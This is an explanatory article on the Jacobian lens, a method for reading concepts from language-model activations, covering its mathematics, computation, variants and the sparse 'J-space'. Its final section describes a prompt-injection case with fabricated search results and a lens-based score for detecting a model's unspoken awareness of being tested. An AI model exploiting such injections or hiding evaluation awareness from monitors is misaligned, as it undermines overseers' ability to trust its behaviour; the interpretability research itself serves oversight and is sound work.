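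Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions survive this averaging. For a direction v of length 1, they split the size of the average effect into three factors:

‖Jₗv‖ = a · ρ_τ · ρ_c.

- The magnitude a is the average length of Kv, the change that v produces in the final layer.
- The lag coherence ρ_τ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the changes at different later positions agree.
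- The context coherence ρ_c, also between 0 and 1, measures how well the changes agree between contexts.

Suppose one direction moves the output by 2 in 60% of contexts and by −2 in the other 40%. Its magnitude is 2, but its context coherence is only 0.2, so its average effect is 0.4. A direction that moves the output by 1 in every context has an average effect of 1, so the lens gives it more weight even though its effect on any single prompt is smaller. If the first direction's effects were split evenly between 2 and −2, they would cancel, and the direction would be missing from the J-lens despite having a causal effect on every prompt.

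The Jacobian lens formula doesn't take into account how much a direction varies across inputs. Ostrow and colleagues prove that the directions selected by averaging can account for an arbitrarily small or large share of the activations' variance, whereas SAE training favours directions with high variance.

They checked the theory on four open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They fitted a lens to Wikipedia articles at the middle layer, took the 50 directions with the largest average effect, and measured the three factors on news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes. Each token vector is a weighted mixture of directions like these. All three factors fell steadily with rank, and the directions were more coherent than random ones in every model. The product of the factors is large by construction on the text used for fitting, so the result is informative because the pattern also held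 on other kinds of text. Magnitude was less distinctive. In Qwen3-14B, the principal components of the activations matched the J-lens directions on magnitude after the first five.

A more controlled test used a small transformer that had to predict tokens based on three hidden quantities, each moving around its own ring of states. When the quantities differed in how long they persisted, the lens ranked the more persistent ones higher in every training run. When they differed in how fast they moved, it ranked the slower ones higher in every run at one layer and in all but one run at the other. The order also matched the prediction when a second signal sometimes reversed the meaning of a token, though the results were noisier.

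The preference for slow changes comes from weighting all later positions equally. Ostrow and colleagues change this weighting by multiplying the effect at distance τ by e^(−iωτ) before averaging. Setting ω = 0 gives the ordinary average. Other values pick out effects that oscillate at ω radians per token, which might make it possible to isolate fast-changing information such as syntax. So far they have tested these variants only on the small tasks.

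### Computing the lens

The published procedure avoids computing every K(t, t′) separately:

1. Run the model on a prompt of 128 tokens and store the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Choose one of the d entries of the final vector. Put a gradient of 1 on that entry at every position and propagate it backwards through the network. At each source position t, this gives the derivative of the entry's sum over all positions t′ ≥ t.
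3. Average the result over source positions. This fills one row of Jₗ, for all layers at once.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other entries, then average the matrices over 1,000 prompts.

Step 2 adds up the effects on later positions instead of averaging them. According to *REVEAL* (2026), replacing the sum with a mean generally changes how much each source position counts. In a text of three tokens, position 1 can affect three positions and position 3 only itself. The sum gives equal weight to all six pairs of source and affected positions. Averaging for each source position first would make the single pair from position 3 count three times as much as each pair from position 1. When all prompts have the same length, the sum differs from a plain average over pairs only by a constant factor, which the normalisation in the readout removes.

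Computing the lens takes one forward pass and d backward passes per prompt, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes. For a model with d = 4,096, a lens based on 1,000 prompts takes about 4.1 million backward passes, though researchers run many of them in parallel. They have to compute the lens only once per model. Each readout then takes one extra matrix multiplication per layer.

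Finding only a few directions takes less compute. Since v_q = Jₗᵀw_q, one backward pass per prompt gives the vector for one token if the gradient at each position is set to w_q instead of a single 1. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) uses a similar shortcut to find the effect of one chosen direction in a constant number of passes, regardless of d.

The J-lens needs far fewer than 1,000 prompts for most purposes. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues varied the number of prompts from 1 to 1,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With as few as 10, the J-lens did better than the logit lens and another established lens, and more prompts brought only modest gains. This may be partly because a single prompt of 128 tokens contains 8,256 pairs of source and target positions.

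*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, describes a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B with 25 prompts. The reviewer also fitted a lens to a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model using four prompts, which took about an hour on eight H200 processors. This lens seemed to work reasonably well, though the reviewer did not check it closely.

### Design choices

The choice of target layer matters somewhat. By default, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues take derivatives of the next-to-last layer for Sonnet 4.5, because including the last block sometimes added noise to the readouts. They suggest that the last block specialises in calibrating the next-token prediction. The target layer matters much more in looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that using the final state as the target failed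 on both looped models, while other targets worked with the same fitting procedure.

A change to an activation can affect later positions by changing the information that attention moves, where attention goes, or both. The frozen-attention variant blocks gradients through the queries and keys, which leaves only the first route. Ablating its vectors could affect the output more than ablating the standard ones, but the standard lens was slightly better at finding the concepts the model was using as intermediate steps. Because freezing attention discards a real causal effect, the larger ablation effect suggests that derivatives of the attention pattern add a lot of noise to the average.

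Researchers can also restrict the average to the current position or to strictly later ones. The review reports that variants limited to a single position score only mildly better than the logit lens in the published results, and it attributes most of the J-lens's advantage to its use of future positions. In the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for example, earlier research indicates that models retrieve facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" at the token "Jordan", before the text shows which fact is needed. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next token, but strengthening it in the activations at "Jordan" makes the word more likely later, an effect that a lens limited to one position would miss.

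For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also tried medians instead of means, different kinds of text, and leaving out certain positions, but none of these meaningfully improved on the default.

The method may not work on every model. *J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failed attempt to reproduce the method's results on that older model. A coding error is unlikely to explain the failure, because setting Jₗ to the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the derivatives matched the measured effects of small changes to within one part in a million.

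Two variants estimate the Jacobians differently. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* aims to reduce errors that may build up as gradients travel back through many layers. The R-lens modifies only the backward pass, for example by treating the variance in a normalisation step as a constant, so the activations don't change. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes the J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey, which sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters and averages the Jacobians within each one. It then combines the eight averages into a single matrix per layer, using separate weights, some of which can be negative.

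### Average derivatives and regression slopes

The J-lens seems to have both a causal and a correlational interpretation. It averages the derivative of the output with respect to an activation, and that derivative is the effect of a very small intervention. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) relates the average derivative to ordinary regression, which uses only correlations.

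The link is Stein's identity. For a single variable x with a standard Gaussian density p, the slope of the density is p′(x) = −x·p(x). Integrating by parts gives

E[f′(x)] = ∫ f′(x)p(x)dx = −∫ f(x)p′(x)dx = ∫ x·f(x)p(x)dx = E[x·f(x)].

The left side is the average derivative of f. The right side is the covariance of x and f(x), which is also the least-squares slope because x has a variance of 1. The two sides are equal even when f is far from linear. For f(x) = x³, the average derivative is 3E[x²] = 3, and the covariance is E[x⁴] = 3.

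With many coordinates and a covariance matrix Σ, the identity becomes

E[∂f/∂h] = Σ⁻¹Cov(h, f).

If activations were Gaussian and the output depended only on them, a researcher could obtain the J-lens by recording activations and outputs and fitting a regression, without taking any derivatives.

The toy model with two correlated coordinates shows why this is possible. Its output is y = 2·x₁, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. The covariances of y with the two coordinates are (2, 1.8), so both look important. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ corrects for the correlation between them:

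Σ⁻¹(2, 1.8) = (2, 0).

This is the same as the gradient. Regression gives the right answer here because it includes every variable that affects y. Once it has accounted for x₁, x₂ explains nothing more about y.

Now give y another cause:

y = 2·x₁ + 3·u.

Suppose u always equals x₂, but the model reads u from another token position. An earlier word might have supplied the same information to both positions. In every recording y equals 2·x₁ + 3·x₂, so regression on this position's activation gives (2, 3). The gradient with respect to this activation is still (2, 0), because the model reads the other copy. The regression predicts that adding 1 to x₂ here would raise y by 3, but y would stay the same.

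Yan and colleagues treat the later output as a function of the activation h at one position, but in a transformer the output also depends on the activations c at other positions. If we write the output as g(h, c), regression estimates the slope of E[g(h, c) | h], which includes both the direct effect of h and any change in g that comes from c varying along with h. The J-lens holds the other positions' activations at that layer fixed, so it measures only the effect of h. Attention often copies the same information to several positions, so the difference should matter in practice.

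This is a good reason to call J-lens directions causal, but the derivatives measure only the effects of small changes, averaged over ordinary inputs. In the earlier variation on the toy model, where x₂ affects y only when x₂ exceeds 4, the average derivative with respect to x₂ is about 0.0003, but steering x₂ by 6 raises y by about 20. Steering along a direction can therefore have a large effect even when its J-lens value is low. *J-Space* also points out that showing that a direction matters on a particular prompt still requires an intervention on that prompt.

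### Curvature and non-Gaussian activations

No linear map can reproduce a curved function. For example, if x is a standard Gaussian and f(x) = x², the average derivative and the least-squares slope are both zero, so a linear lens captures none of the variation in f. Yan and colleagues call the part of a function that no linear map can capture the nonlinear error.

Their other error is the difference between the average derivative and the least-squares slope when the activations are not Gaussian. In the general form of Stein's identity, the average derivative is

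E[∂f/∂h] = −E[f(h)s(h)ᵀ], where s(h) = ∇log p(h).

For Gaussian activations, s(h) is −Σ⁻¹(h − μ), which gives the regression formula. Otherwise, s(h) is this linear term plus a remainder r(h), and the least-squares slope equals the average derivative plus the covariance between the output and r(h).

The regression slope and the average derivative can differ greatly when a feature is sparse. Suppose a feature is close to 0 on 99% of inputs and close to 1 on the rest, and later layers compute max(0, 2x − 1). The output is 0 when the feature is off and about 1 when it is on, so the regression slope is about 1. The derivative is 0 when the feature is off and 2 when it is on, so its average over all inputs is 0.02.

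The reviewer Anthropic commissioned uses similar reasoning to explain why derivatives might be better than regression for reading a model's current thoughts. When a model is thinking about basketball, later layers work out many related concepts, and a regression will learn to predict those too. An infinitesimal change is too small to trigger that further processing, so the derivative stays closer to what the activation contains now. However, Stein's identity rules out this explanation when activations are Gaussian and nothing else affects the output, so the explanation depends on features being sparse or on information at other positions.

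In the sparse example, turning the feature on by changing it from 0 to 1 changes the output by 1, as the regression predicts, but the average derivative predicts a change of 0.02. The J-lens can greatly underestimate the effect of an ordinary change in a feature when the feature affects the output only above a threshold.

In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that both errors shrink as the source layer gets closer to the target. They think this explains why J-lens readouts are noisy in early layers. The trend is plausible because fewer nonlinear steps separate the two layers, but their combined error is hard to interpret. It adds the square of an error in the output to the square of a difference between slopes, which are different kinds of quantity. Both errors would also be zero in the toy example with the outside cause, where everything is linear and Gaussian, even though the regression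 slope for x₂ is wrong by 3.

Ostrow and colleagues object to the Gaussian argument itself, because transformer activations have heavy tails, including the massive activations that also distort SAEs. They also note that an average of Jacobians need not resemble any of the individual Jacobians. In one of their examples, every matrix has a few large singular values and many small ones, but the strong directions differ from sample to sample, so the singular values of the average are all nearly equal.

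### The position pairs that carry most of the effect

The average in Jₗ counts every pair of positions equally, but some pairs have far larger Jacobians than others. Yan and colleagues define the Jacobian energy of a pair as

Eₗ(t, t′) = ‖∂z(t′)/∂hₗ(t)‖²,

and measured it for Qwen3-8B. A small fraction of the pairs accounted for most of the energy, and this concentration increased in later layers, although the total energy decreased.

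The strongest pairs formed two patterns. In one, the source and target positions were the same or close together, so the activation mainly affected the next few tokens. In the other, a few positions affected many later ones or were affected by many earlier ones.

If most pairs add little but noise, leaving them out should improve the lens. Yan and colleagues tested this on six tasks with known intermediate concepts, such as the unspoken middle step in a two-step question. They fitted every lens to the same 200 texts. In the table, the concept score is higher when one of these concepts is among the top ten tokens at more layers and positions. The other column shows the average number of consecutive final layers at which the top token matches the true next token.

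| Position pairs in the average | Concept score | Layers matching the next token |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.7 | 0.94 |
| Top 50% by energy | 18.6 | 0.98 |
| Top 20% | 22.1 | 1.00 |
| Top 10% | 22.0 | 1.00 |
| Top 1% | 16.5 | 0.98 |
| All except t′ = t | 15.0 | 0.63 |
| Only t′ = t | 17.1 | 1.00 |

Keeping the top 10% or 20% improved the concept score by about 18%. It helped on five of the six tasks, but the score fell slightly on questions that require several steps of reasoning, from 16.6 to 16.4 with the top 20% and to 15.8 with the top 10%. Yan and colleagues tested only one model and describe the study as work in progress.

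The last two rows do not support the clean split the researchers had hoped for, in which same-position pairs carry predictions of the next token and the other pairs carry the concepts. Removing the same-position pairs lowered both scores, and using only those pairs still gave 91% of the original concept score.

Energy measures only the size of an effect. Two high-energy pairs can cancel in the average if they push the output in opposite directions, so a filter based on Ostrow and colleagues' coherence factors might select a different set.

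### Words of more than one token

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it has no vector for a word that the model splits into several tokens. For example, while Sonnet 4.5 read a transcript about blackmail, the J-lens showed only the fragment "black". A derivative for the whole word is hard to define because the probability of the second fragment depends on the model having already produced the first.

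Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore built the template lens, which estimates directions from examples. They started with about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages for each word w, ending just before w would naturally appear. They averaged the model's activations at the end of these passages to get μ_w, and computed

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ),

where μ is the average for the other words, Σ is the covariance of the activations, and λ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable.

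The template is the regression counterpart of the J-lens. Let g be 1 when the next word is w and 0 otherwise. The covariance of g with the activation h is proportional to μ_w − μ, so the least-squares slope Σ⁻¹Cov(h, g) points in the same direction as the template, apart from the effect of λ. By Stein's identity, this would also be the direction of the average gradient of w's probability with respect to h if activations were Gaussian and the next word depended only on the activation at that position.

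The template lens produced "blackmail" for the transcript and "photosynthesis" for a question where the J-lens produced, at best, "phot". On 126 questions with an unspoken intermediate concept, the J-lens identified the concept much less often when the word had more tokens, while the template lens was about equally reliable at every length. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the template vectors affected the output. When they asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and swapped the template vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven, the model's answer changed from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the J-lens vectors of the two names' first tokens did not have this effect.

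In early layers, the template lens also sometimes shows the word the model will eventually output instead of the concept it is processing. This weakness is typical of regression, which draws on any information in the activation that predicts the later word, whether or not the model uses it from there. In the toy example with an outside cause, a template for high values of y would point along (2, 3), giving most of its weight to x₂, which has no effect from that position.

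Some words appeared near the top of the readout in many unrelated transcripts, and the researchers had to filter them out. At the final layer, when the model's next word was in the lens's vocabulary, it was among the top ten templates only 67% of the time. Each word takes a few hundred forward passes, so covering all possible phrases this way would be impractical.

The oracle lens removes the need for a fixed list. The researchers first trained a model, the reconstructor, to turn any phrase into an approximate template vector. They then froze it and used reinforcement learning to train another model, the oracle, to propose a few phrases for an activation. The oracle's reward depends on how well a nonnegative combination of the phrases' vectors rebuilds the activation. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases accounted for an average of 31% of the variance in held-out activations, after the activations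 were rescaled to have equal variance in all directions.

The phrases can be more specific than single words. When a user described taking a dangerous dose of acetaminophen, the oracle lens produced a phrase about the dose being toxic before the model began its reply. Freezing the reconstructor makes it harder for the oracle to encode information in a way that only the reconstructor can decode. However, the vectors still come from templates, so a phrase that fits an activation well may describe something that is correlated with the model's computation but is not part of it.

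*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) takes a simpler approach. It treats the top tokens from a J-lens or R-lens as possible beginnings of concepts, completes them using the original prompt, and scores each completed concept against the activation. The method needs no vocabulary chosen in advance, but it can find a concept only if the lens ranks a useful first token highly enough.

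## The J-space: a few active directions out of many

The Jacobian lens has one vector per token, and a vocabulary can contain 100,000 tokens or more. The residual stream usually has only a few thousand dimensions, so the vectors cannot all be orthogonal. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines the J-space as the set of points that can be reached by combining only a few of these vectors, rather than the subspace they span.

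### Why the vectors do not form a small subspace

A million vectors can all lie in one plane, so a set of vectors can outnumber the dimensions of a space without spanning it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore measured what fraction of the dimensions captures a given share of the variance among the J-lens vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The fraction is small in early layers. It rises sharply about a third of the way through the network, and the vectors spread over most of the residual stream. It rises again near the output, where Jₗ approaches the identity matrix.

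How much of the space counts as "most" depends on the measure. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, had an AI agent run similar measurements on open models, using the vectors of 4,096 common tokens. The agent computed the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. It equals the number of directions if all have the same variance, and falls towards 1 as one of them dominates. In the middle layers it was between 200 and 600.

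The two results are compatible. Suppose a space has 1,000 dimensions, and the vectors have a variance of 10 along 100 of them and 1 along the other 900. Capturing 90% of the variance takes 810 dimensions, but the participation ratio is only 331.

Ostrow and colleagues show where this unevenness comes from. The singular value decomposition splits the average Jacobian into channels, each of which reads from a direction rᵢ, multiplies by a strength σᵢ and writes along a direction uᵢ. The J-lens vector of token q is then

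v_q = Σ σᵢ(uᵢ·w_q)rᵢ.

Every token's vector is a mixture of the same input directions, with extra weight on the strong channels. The vectors can therefore span the whole space and still have larger components along a few hundred directions.

### A union of cones

For a sparsity level k, the J-space contains every point of the form

Σ aᵢvᵢ, with all aᵢ ≥ 0 and i running over some set of k tokens.

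Each set of k tokens gives one cone, and the J-space is the union of all the cones. With 100,000 tokens and k = 25, there are about 10¹⁰⁰ cones.

The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in this union of cones, and the non-J-space component is the remainder. Different activations have different nearest cones, so no single matrix can extract the J-space component from all of them. The J-space component of a sum of activations can also differ from the sum of their J-space components.

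The paper's text describes cones of nonnegative combinations, but its formula uses the span of each set of k vectors, which also allows negative coefficients. The cones are the right reading because the experiments look for nonnegative combinations. For example, if the only J-lens vector is (1, 0), for "spider", and the activation is (−2, 1), the nearest point in the cone is zero. The nearest point in the span is (−2, 0), which would give a large "spider" component to an activation that points away from "spider".

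Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also propose a way to compare two versions of the J-space, such as one with single tokens and one with added phrases. They measure the distance from each activation to both versions, then compute the root mean square of the difference between the two distances over all activations. Two versions can be close by this measure without sharing any vectors. However, the measure compares only distances. From the activation (1, 0), the rays along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) are both 0.6 away, so the measured difference is zero even though the nearest points on the two rays differ.

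### Gradient pursuit

Nobody can search 10¹⁰⁰ cones, so researchers approximate the nearest point with a greedy method, gradient pursuit. Wang and Reid, in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, give the steps of their implementation:

1. Scale every J-lens vector to length 1 and set the residual r to the activation h.
2. Select the vector with the largest positive inner product with r.
3. Refit the coefficients of all the selected vectors together, keeping them nonnegative, to bring their combination as close as possible to h.
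4. Set r to h minus this combination and return to step 2. Stop after k vectors, or when no inner product is positive.

Take three tokens with the vectors

- spider = (1, 0, 0)
- spiders = (0.96, 0.28, 0)
- web = (0.6, 0, 0.8)

and the activation h = 3·spider + 2·web = (4.2, 0, 1.6). The inner products with h are 4.20 for "spider", 4.03 for "spiders" and 3.80 for "web". Taking the top two gives "spider" and "spiders", although the activation contains no "spiders" at all. That token scores well only because its vector is close to that of "spider".

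Pursuit also selects "spider" first, with a coefficient of 4.2. This leaves a residual of (0, 0, 1.6), whose inner product is 0 with both "spider" and "spiders" and 1.28 with "web", so pursuit selects "web" next. Refitting gives coefficients of 3 for "spider" and 2 for "web", with no residual. The best nonnegative combination of "spider" and "spiders" would miss 13% of the activation's squared length.

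The method's name comes from the refit, which follows the gradient of the squared error instead of solving for the coefficients directly. In the example, the first step raises the "web" coefficient from 0 to 1.28. The combination now overshoots along "spider", so the next step lowers the "spider" coefficient from 4.2 to 3.43. Further steps converge on 3 for "spider" and 2 for "web".

Wang and Reid compared pursuit with the top eight tokens of the ordinary readout on three open models. Tokens that differed only in capitalisation or number, like "spider" and "spiders", appeared together in 30% to 37% of the top-eight lists but in at most 0.3% of the pursuit lists. The average overlap between the two lists, measured as shared tokens divided by all distinct tokens, was between 0.07 and 0.24. This measure understates the agreement if the lists differ in length, since a list of 25 tokens can score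 at most 0.32 against a list of eight.

The choice of method can change the conclusion. On a question about the largest land animal, unspoken concepts in the top-eight readout of Qwen3.6-27B appeared to fade in the last layers relative to words the model writes. With pursuit, they stayed level or rose relative to those words.

Ranking tokens by inner product is still useful because it also gives the lowest-scoring tokens, which a nonnegative combination leaves out. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) applies both methods to the same directions.

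Pursuit can also choose the wrong vectors. Suppose a model adds two tokens' vectors, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), to make the activation (1.6, 0), and a third token has the vector (1, 0). Pursuit selects the third token, which has the largest inner product with the activation, and stops because no residual remains. Both descriptions are exact, so we can't tell from the activation alone which one the model used. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues warn that while a concept is still forming, pursuit may select something correlated with it and find the concept itself only a few layers later. In one arithmetic problem with the intermediate result 21, the selected tokens included 26 and 29.

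### Which layers carry content

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found meaningful J-space content in Sonnet 4.5 from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. To locate these boundaries, they first compared the J-lens vectors of different layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely the similarities between all pairs of tokens at one layer match those at another. The layers fell into an early block, a long middle block and a short final block.

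The readouts change at about the same depths. In the early layers, the scores look like noise and the top token is almost no help in predicting the next word. In the middle layers, the same token tends to stay on top across neighbouring positions, as expected for a topic or an intermediate result. In the last layers, this persistence disappears and the top token usually matches the model's next word.

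The blocks appear even with a small sample of text. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text, *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) found the division between early and late layers with a lens fitted to a single prompt. The pattern from 100 prompts closely resembled the one from 1,000.

All these statistics come from the lens, so early layers might seem empty only because the lens cannot read them. Wang and Reid found a clear example in Huginn, a model that applies the same four layers repeatedly. They fitted lenses to different target depths and asked the model for the capital of "the country famous for sushi". With the target after the fourth repetition, "Tokyo" ranked first at repetitions 2 and 3. As they moved the target later, it ranked first at repetition 7, then at 10 and 11, then at 14 and 15. The answer was present throughout, but the repetitions at which the lens could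 read it changed with the target.

For Sonnet 4.5, one experiment supports the lower boundary without using the lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country, and replaced the country's input vector with a mixture of two countries:

(1 − α)·e_B + α·e_A.

They then raised α from 0 to 1 and tracked where the activation lay on the line between the two unmixed cases. In early layers, it moved smoothly with α. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed near one country's activation as α rose, then jumped to the other's. The result held across 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. The model's processing therefore changes at this depth, though the earlier layers could still hold concepts that the lens misses.

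The upper boundary depends more on judgement. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues call their choice somewhat post hoc, and they have no principled definition that separates a concept the model is using from a word it is about to produce.

### How many vectors are active

Pursuit keeps selecting vectors as long as any inner product is positive, so the number it selects is not very informative. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore ran it on J-lens vectors and on an equal number of random directions. They define occupancy as the number of J-lens vectors selected before the next one improves the reconstruction less than the next random direction does. If the 26th J-lens vector captured another 0.20% of the variance and the 26th random direction captured another 0.25%, occupancy would be about 25.

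In Sonnet 4.5, occupancy is near zero in the first third of the network and levels off at about 25 in the median case. With the number of vectors set to the median occupancy, the J-lens vectors capture at most 10% of the activation variance beyond what the random directions capture.

The comparison with random directions is needed because a large dictionary will always contain some good matches. In 4,096 dimensions, the best 25 of 100,000 random directions would together capture about 8% of any activation's squared length. On Qwen3.6-27B, Wang and Reid found that 50 J-lens vectors captured only 4.3% of the variance on average, less than one would expect from 50 random directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions. Their average includes the early layers, where the J-lens vectors point in similar directions and cover little of the space.

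A different control could give a different occupancy. A rotated copy of the J-lens vectors would crowd together as much as the originals, so it would probably capture less than evenly spread random directions would, and raise the occupancy. Random directions drawn to follow the activations' variance would capture more and lower the occupancy. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues describe the occupancy control only as a random set of the same size, though they use a rotated copy in a later test on attention heads.

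The sparsity level k is also partly a convention. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues use 10, 16 or 25 vectors in different experiments. A larger k moves more of every activation into the J-space, so the boundary between the two components depends on k. Wang and Reid found no point at which adding vectors stopped helping. In Qwen3.6-27B, 25 vectors captured 91% as much variance as 50 did, so 25 is a reasonable choice there. The figure was only 78% in Ouro and 63% in Huginn, the two models that reuse their layers.

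Some results barely depend on k, the number of vectors used. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) swapped the J-space part of activations with k between 5 and 200, and its behavioural measure stayed between 0.450 and 0.467.

A random subspace can also outperform the J-space. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) trained probes to identify which entity fills which role in a sentence, using either the J-space or a random subspace of the same size. Across a wide range of probe settings, the J-space's best accuracy was 0.645, while the random subspace reached between 0.678 and 0.724. At one layer of Gemma-3-12B, both reached 0.32. So the J-space is not a good general summary of an activation. A list of active words such as "dog", "man" and "bite" leaves out who bit whom, a limitation that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also acknowledge.

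### How many words it holds

Several active vectors can describe one concept, so 25 active vectors may represent fewer than 25 concepts. To count concepts more directly, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 lists of 80 words and read the J-lens at each comma. They counted a word as present if it ranked among the top 25 tokens at any middle layer.

In lists of unrelated words, about six of the words already read were present in the J-space at a time, no matter how long the list grew. Only one or two were present at a single layer, so the count of six partly reflects different layers holding different words.

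Related words behaved differently. After the single word "shark", the readout included "whale", "fish" and "submarine". Within a few items, it included nearly all 80 words of a category, most of which the model had not yet read. This looks more like one active category than 80 remembered words. When a list switched from animals to colours, the first colour displaced most of the animals.

Wang and Reid ran a similar test on open models and counted the words both by rank in the readout and by pursuit with k = 25. For pursuit, they also tried ignoring coefficients below 1% or 5% of the activation's length.

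| Way of counting | Words held by Huginn | Words held by Ouro | Words held by Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| By rank | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Pursuit, no minimum | 3.6 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Pursuit, 1% minimum | 3.6 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| Pursuit, 5% minimum | 2.2 | 4.8 | 0.1 |

Qwen holds two words or almost none, depending on the minimum used. Wang and Reid compare their counts with 25 for Sonnet 4.5, but 25 is the number of active vectors, and the comparable figure is six words.

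### Amplification by MLP blocks

If many parts of the model use J-space content, its weights should respond strongly to J-lens vectors. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tested this by feeding single vectors of length 1 into the next layer's MLP. They defined the gain as the length of the MLP's output divided by the median output length for random directions.

The gain of J-lens vectors is about 1 in early layers, rises to roughly 10 in the middle layers and falls again near the output. By comparison, the directions along which individual MLP neurons write to the residual stream have a gain near 1 throughout.

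A high gain follows partly from how the lens works. J-lens vectors tend to point in directions that the later layers turn into large, consistent changes, and the next MLP is one of those layers. Random mixtures of the lens's channels, chosen without reference to any token, would be a stricter control than fully random directions. The test also feeds in each direction alone, whereas in normal operation the MLP receives it along with the rest of the activation.

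SAE features provide a less circular test, because SAE training does not use derivatives of the output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave each feature's decoder direction a J-lens score for every token and computed the excess kurtosis of the scores. Excess kurtosis is 0 for a normal distribution and large when a few tokens score far above the rest. A feature for numerical limits had an excess kurtosis of 20.9, with "limit" in several forms and languages at the top. A feature for the loop variable in a piece of code had an excess kurtosis of 0.3, and its top tokens were unrelated to its apparent meaning.

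The MLP amplified the features with the highest kurtosis most, while the gain for the bottom half stayed near the random baseline. In the first layers of the middle range, the top 1% had a higher gain than the J-lens vectors. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues take this as a sign that some SAE features match the directions the model uses better than vectors tied to single tokens do.

The share of SAE features aligned with the J-space peaks at about 15% of the dictionary, after excluding features that mainly promote the next word. The aligned features fire less often than average in the later part of the middle range, but more strongly when they do. Many of the other features track syntax and formatting. The 15% figure is approximate because it depends on a kurtosis cut-off and because one SAE feature can mix content from inside and outside the J-space.

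The weights of individual neurons fit the same pattern. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues sorted SAE features by kurtosis into six equal groups and found the feature that best matched each neuron's input weights. If kurtosis made no difference, each group would contain the best match for about 17% of neurons. The highest-kurtosis group contained it for up to 42% of neurons, and the lowest-kurtosis group for 6%. Neurons read from these directions most in the early part of the middle range and write to them most in the later part.

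### Attention heads that relay the J-space

Only attention can carry J-space content to later token positions. Each attention head has a matrix, W_OV, that turns what it reads at one position into what it writes at another. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for heads that do two things to J-lens vectors:

- They amplify them, so that W_OV·v is long compared with its length for random directions.
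- They preserve their identity, so that W_OV·v for "spider" points more towards "spider" than towards other tokens.

The second condition excludes heads that transmit a strong signal but scramble the concepts. The researchers subtracted each head's score on random directions to exclude heads that copy everything. They ranked the heads on both measures, took the worse of each head's two ranks, and kept the best 1% by that rank. They repeated the selection for the rotated copy of the J-lens vectors, for SAE features and for neuron directions. The rotated copy is a useful control because it keeps the angles between the vectors and changes only how they line up with the model's weights. The heads selected for J-lens vectors scored clearly higher on both measures than the heads selected for any of the other sets.

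Removing the outputs of these heads changed the J-space more than it changed the model's predictions. At the most affected layers, 67% of the top 25 J-lens tokens remained, compared with 86% after removing as many random heads from the same layers. The most likely next token changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. In a test where the researchers injected a concept into the user's message and asked the model whether it noticed a thought, the model named the concept 9% of the time, down from 54%. Removing random heads did not lower this rate.

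## Reading, steering and swapping concepts in the J-space

If many parts of a model respond to J-lens vectors, replacing one concept in the J-space with another should change the model's answers predictably. To test this, researchers first have to read which concepts an activation contains.

### Three ways to read an activation

A ranked list of the top 10 or 25 tokens suits a researcher who doesn't know what to look for. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues used such lists for a conversation in which Claude Opus 4.5 had searched for interpretability research and received fabricated results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model's reply ignored these results. At a position inside them, the top tokens included "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison", which suggests that the model classified the results as a prompt injection, text planted to manipulate it.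 This is a hypothesis, since the researchers didn't test whether removing these concepts would change the reply. Neel Nanda, in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, expects the J-lens to be useful mainly for generating hypotheses like this one, with many false positives.

A researcher looking for a particular concept can compare a single token's score, v_q·h, across thousands of positions. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues built a score of this kind for whether Opus 4.6 recognises that it is in a test. They took the average log-probability that the lens gives to "fictional" and "simulation", and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words. They compared this score with the results of natural-language autoencoders, which turn activations into written descriptions and had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions as showing unspoken awareness of a test. In a sample of positions,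 the J-lens score distinguished flagged positions from the others with an AUROC of 0.85.

That isn't accurate enough to find such positions reliably. If the scores of both groups followed normal distributions with the same spread, a cut-off that caught 80% of the flagged positions would also catch about a quarter of the rest, or more than 20,000 positions. The score works better for comparing averages. When researchers rewrote test prompts to look more like real use, the average score fell in all 11 sets of tests, and the drop was statistically significant in eight.

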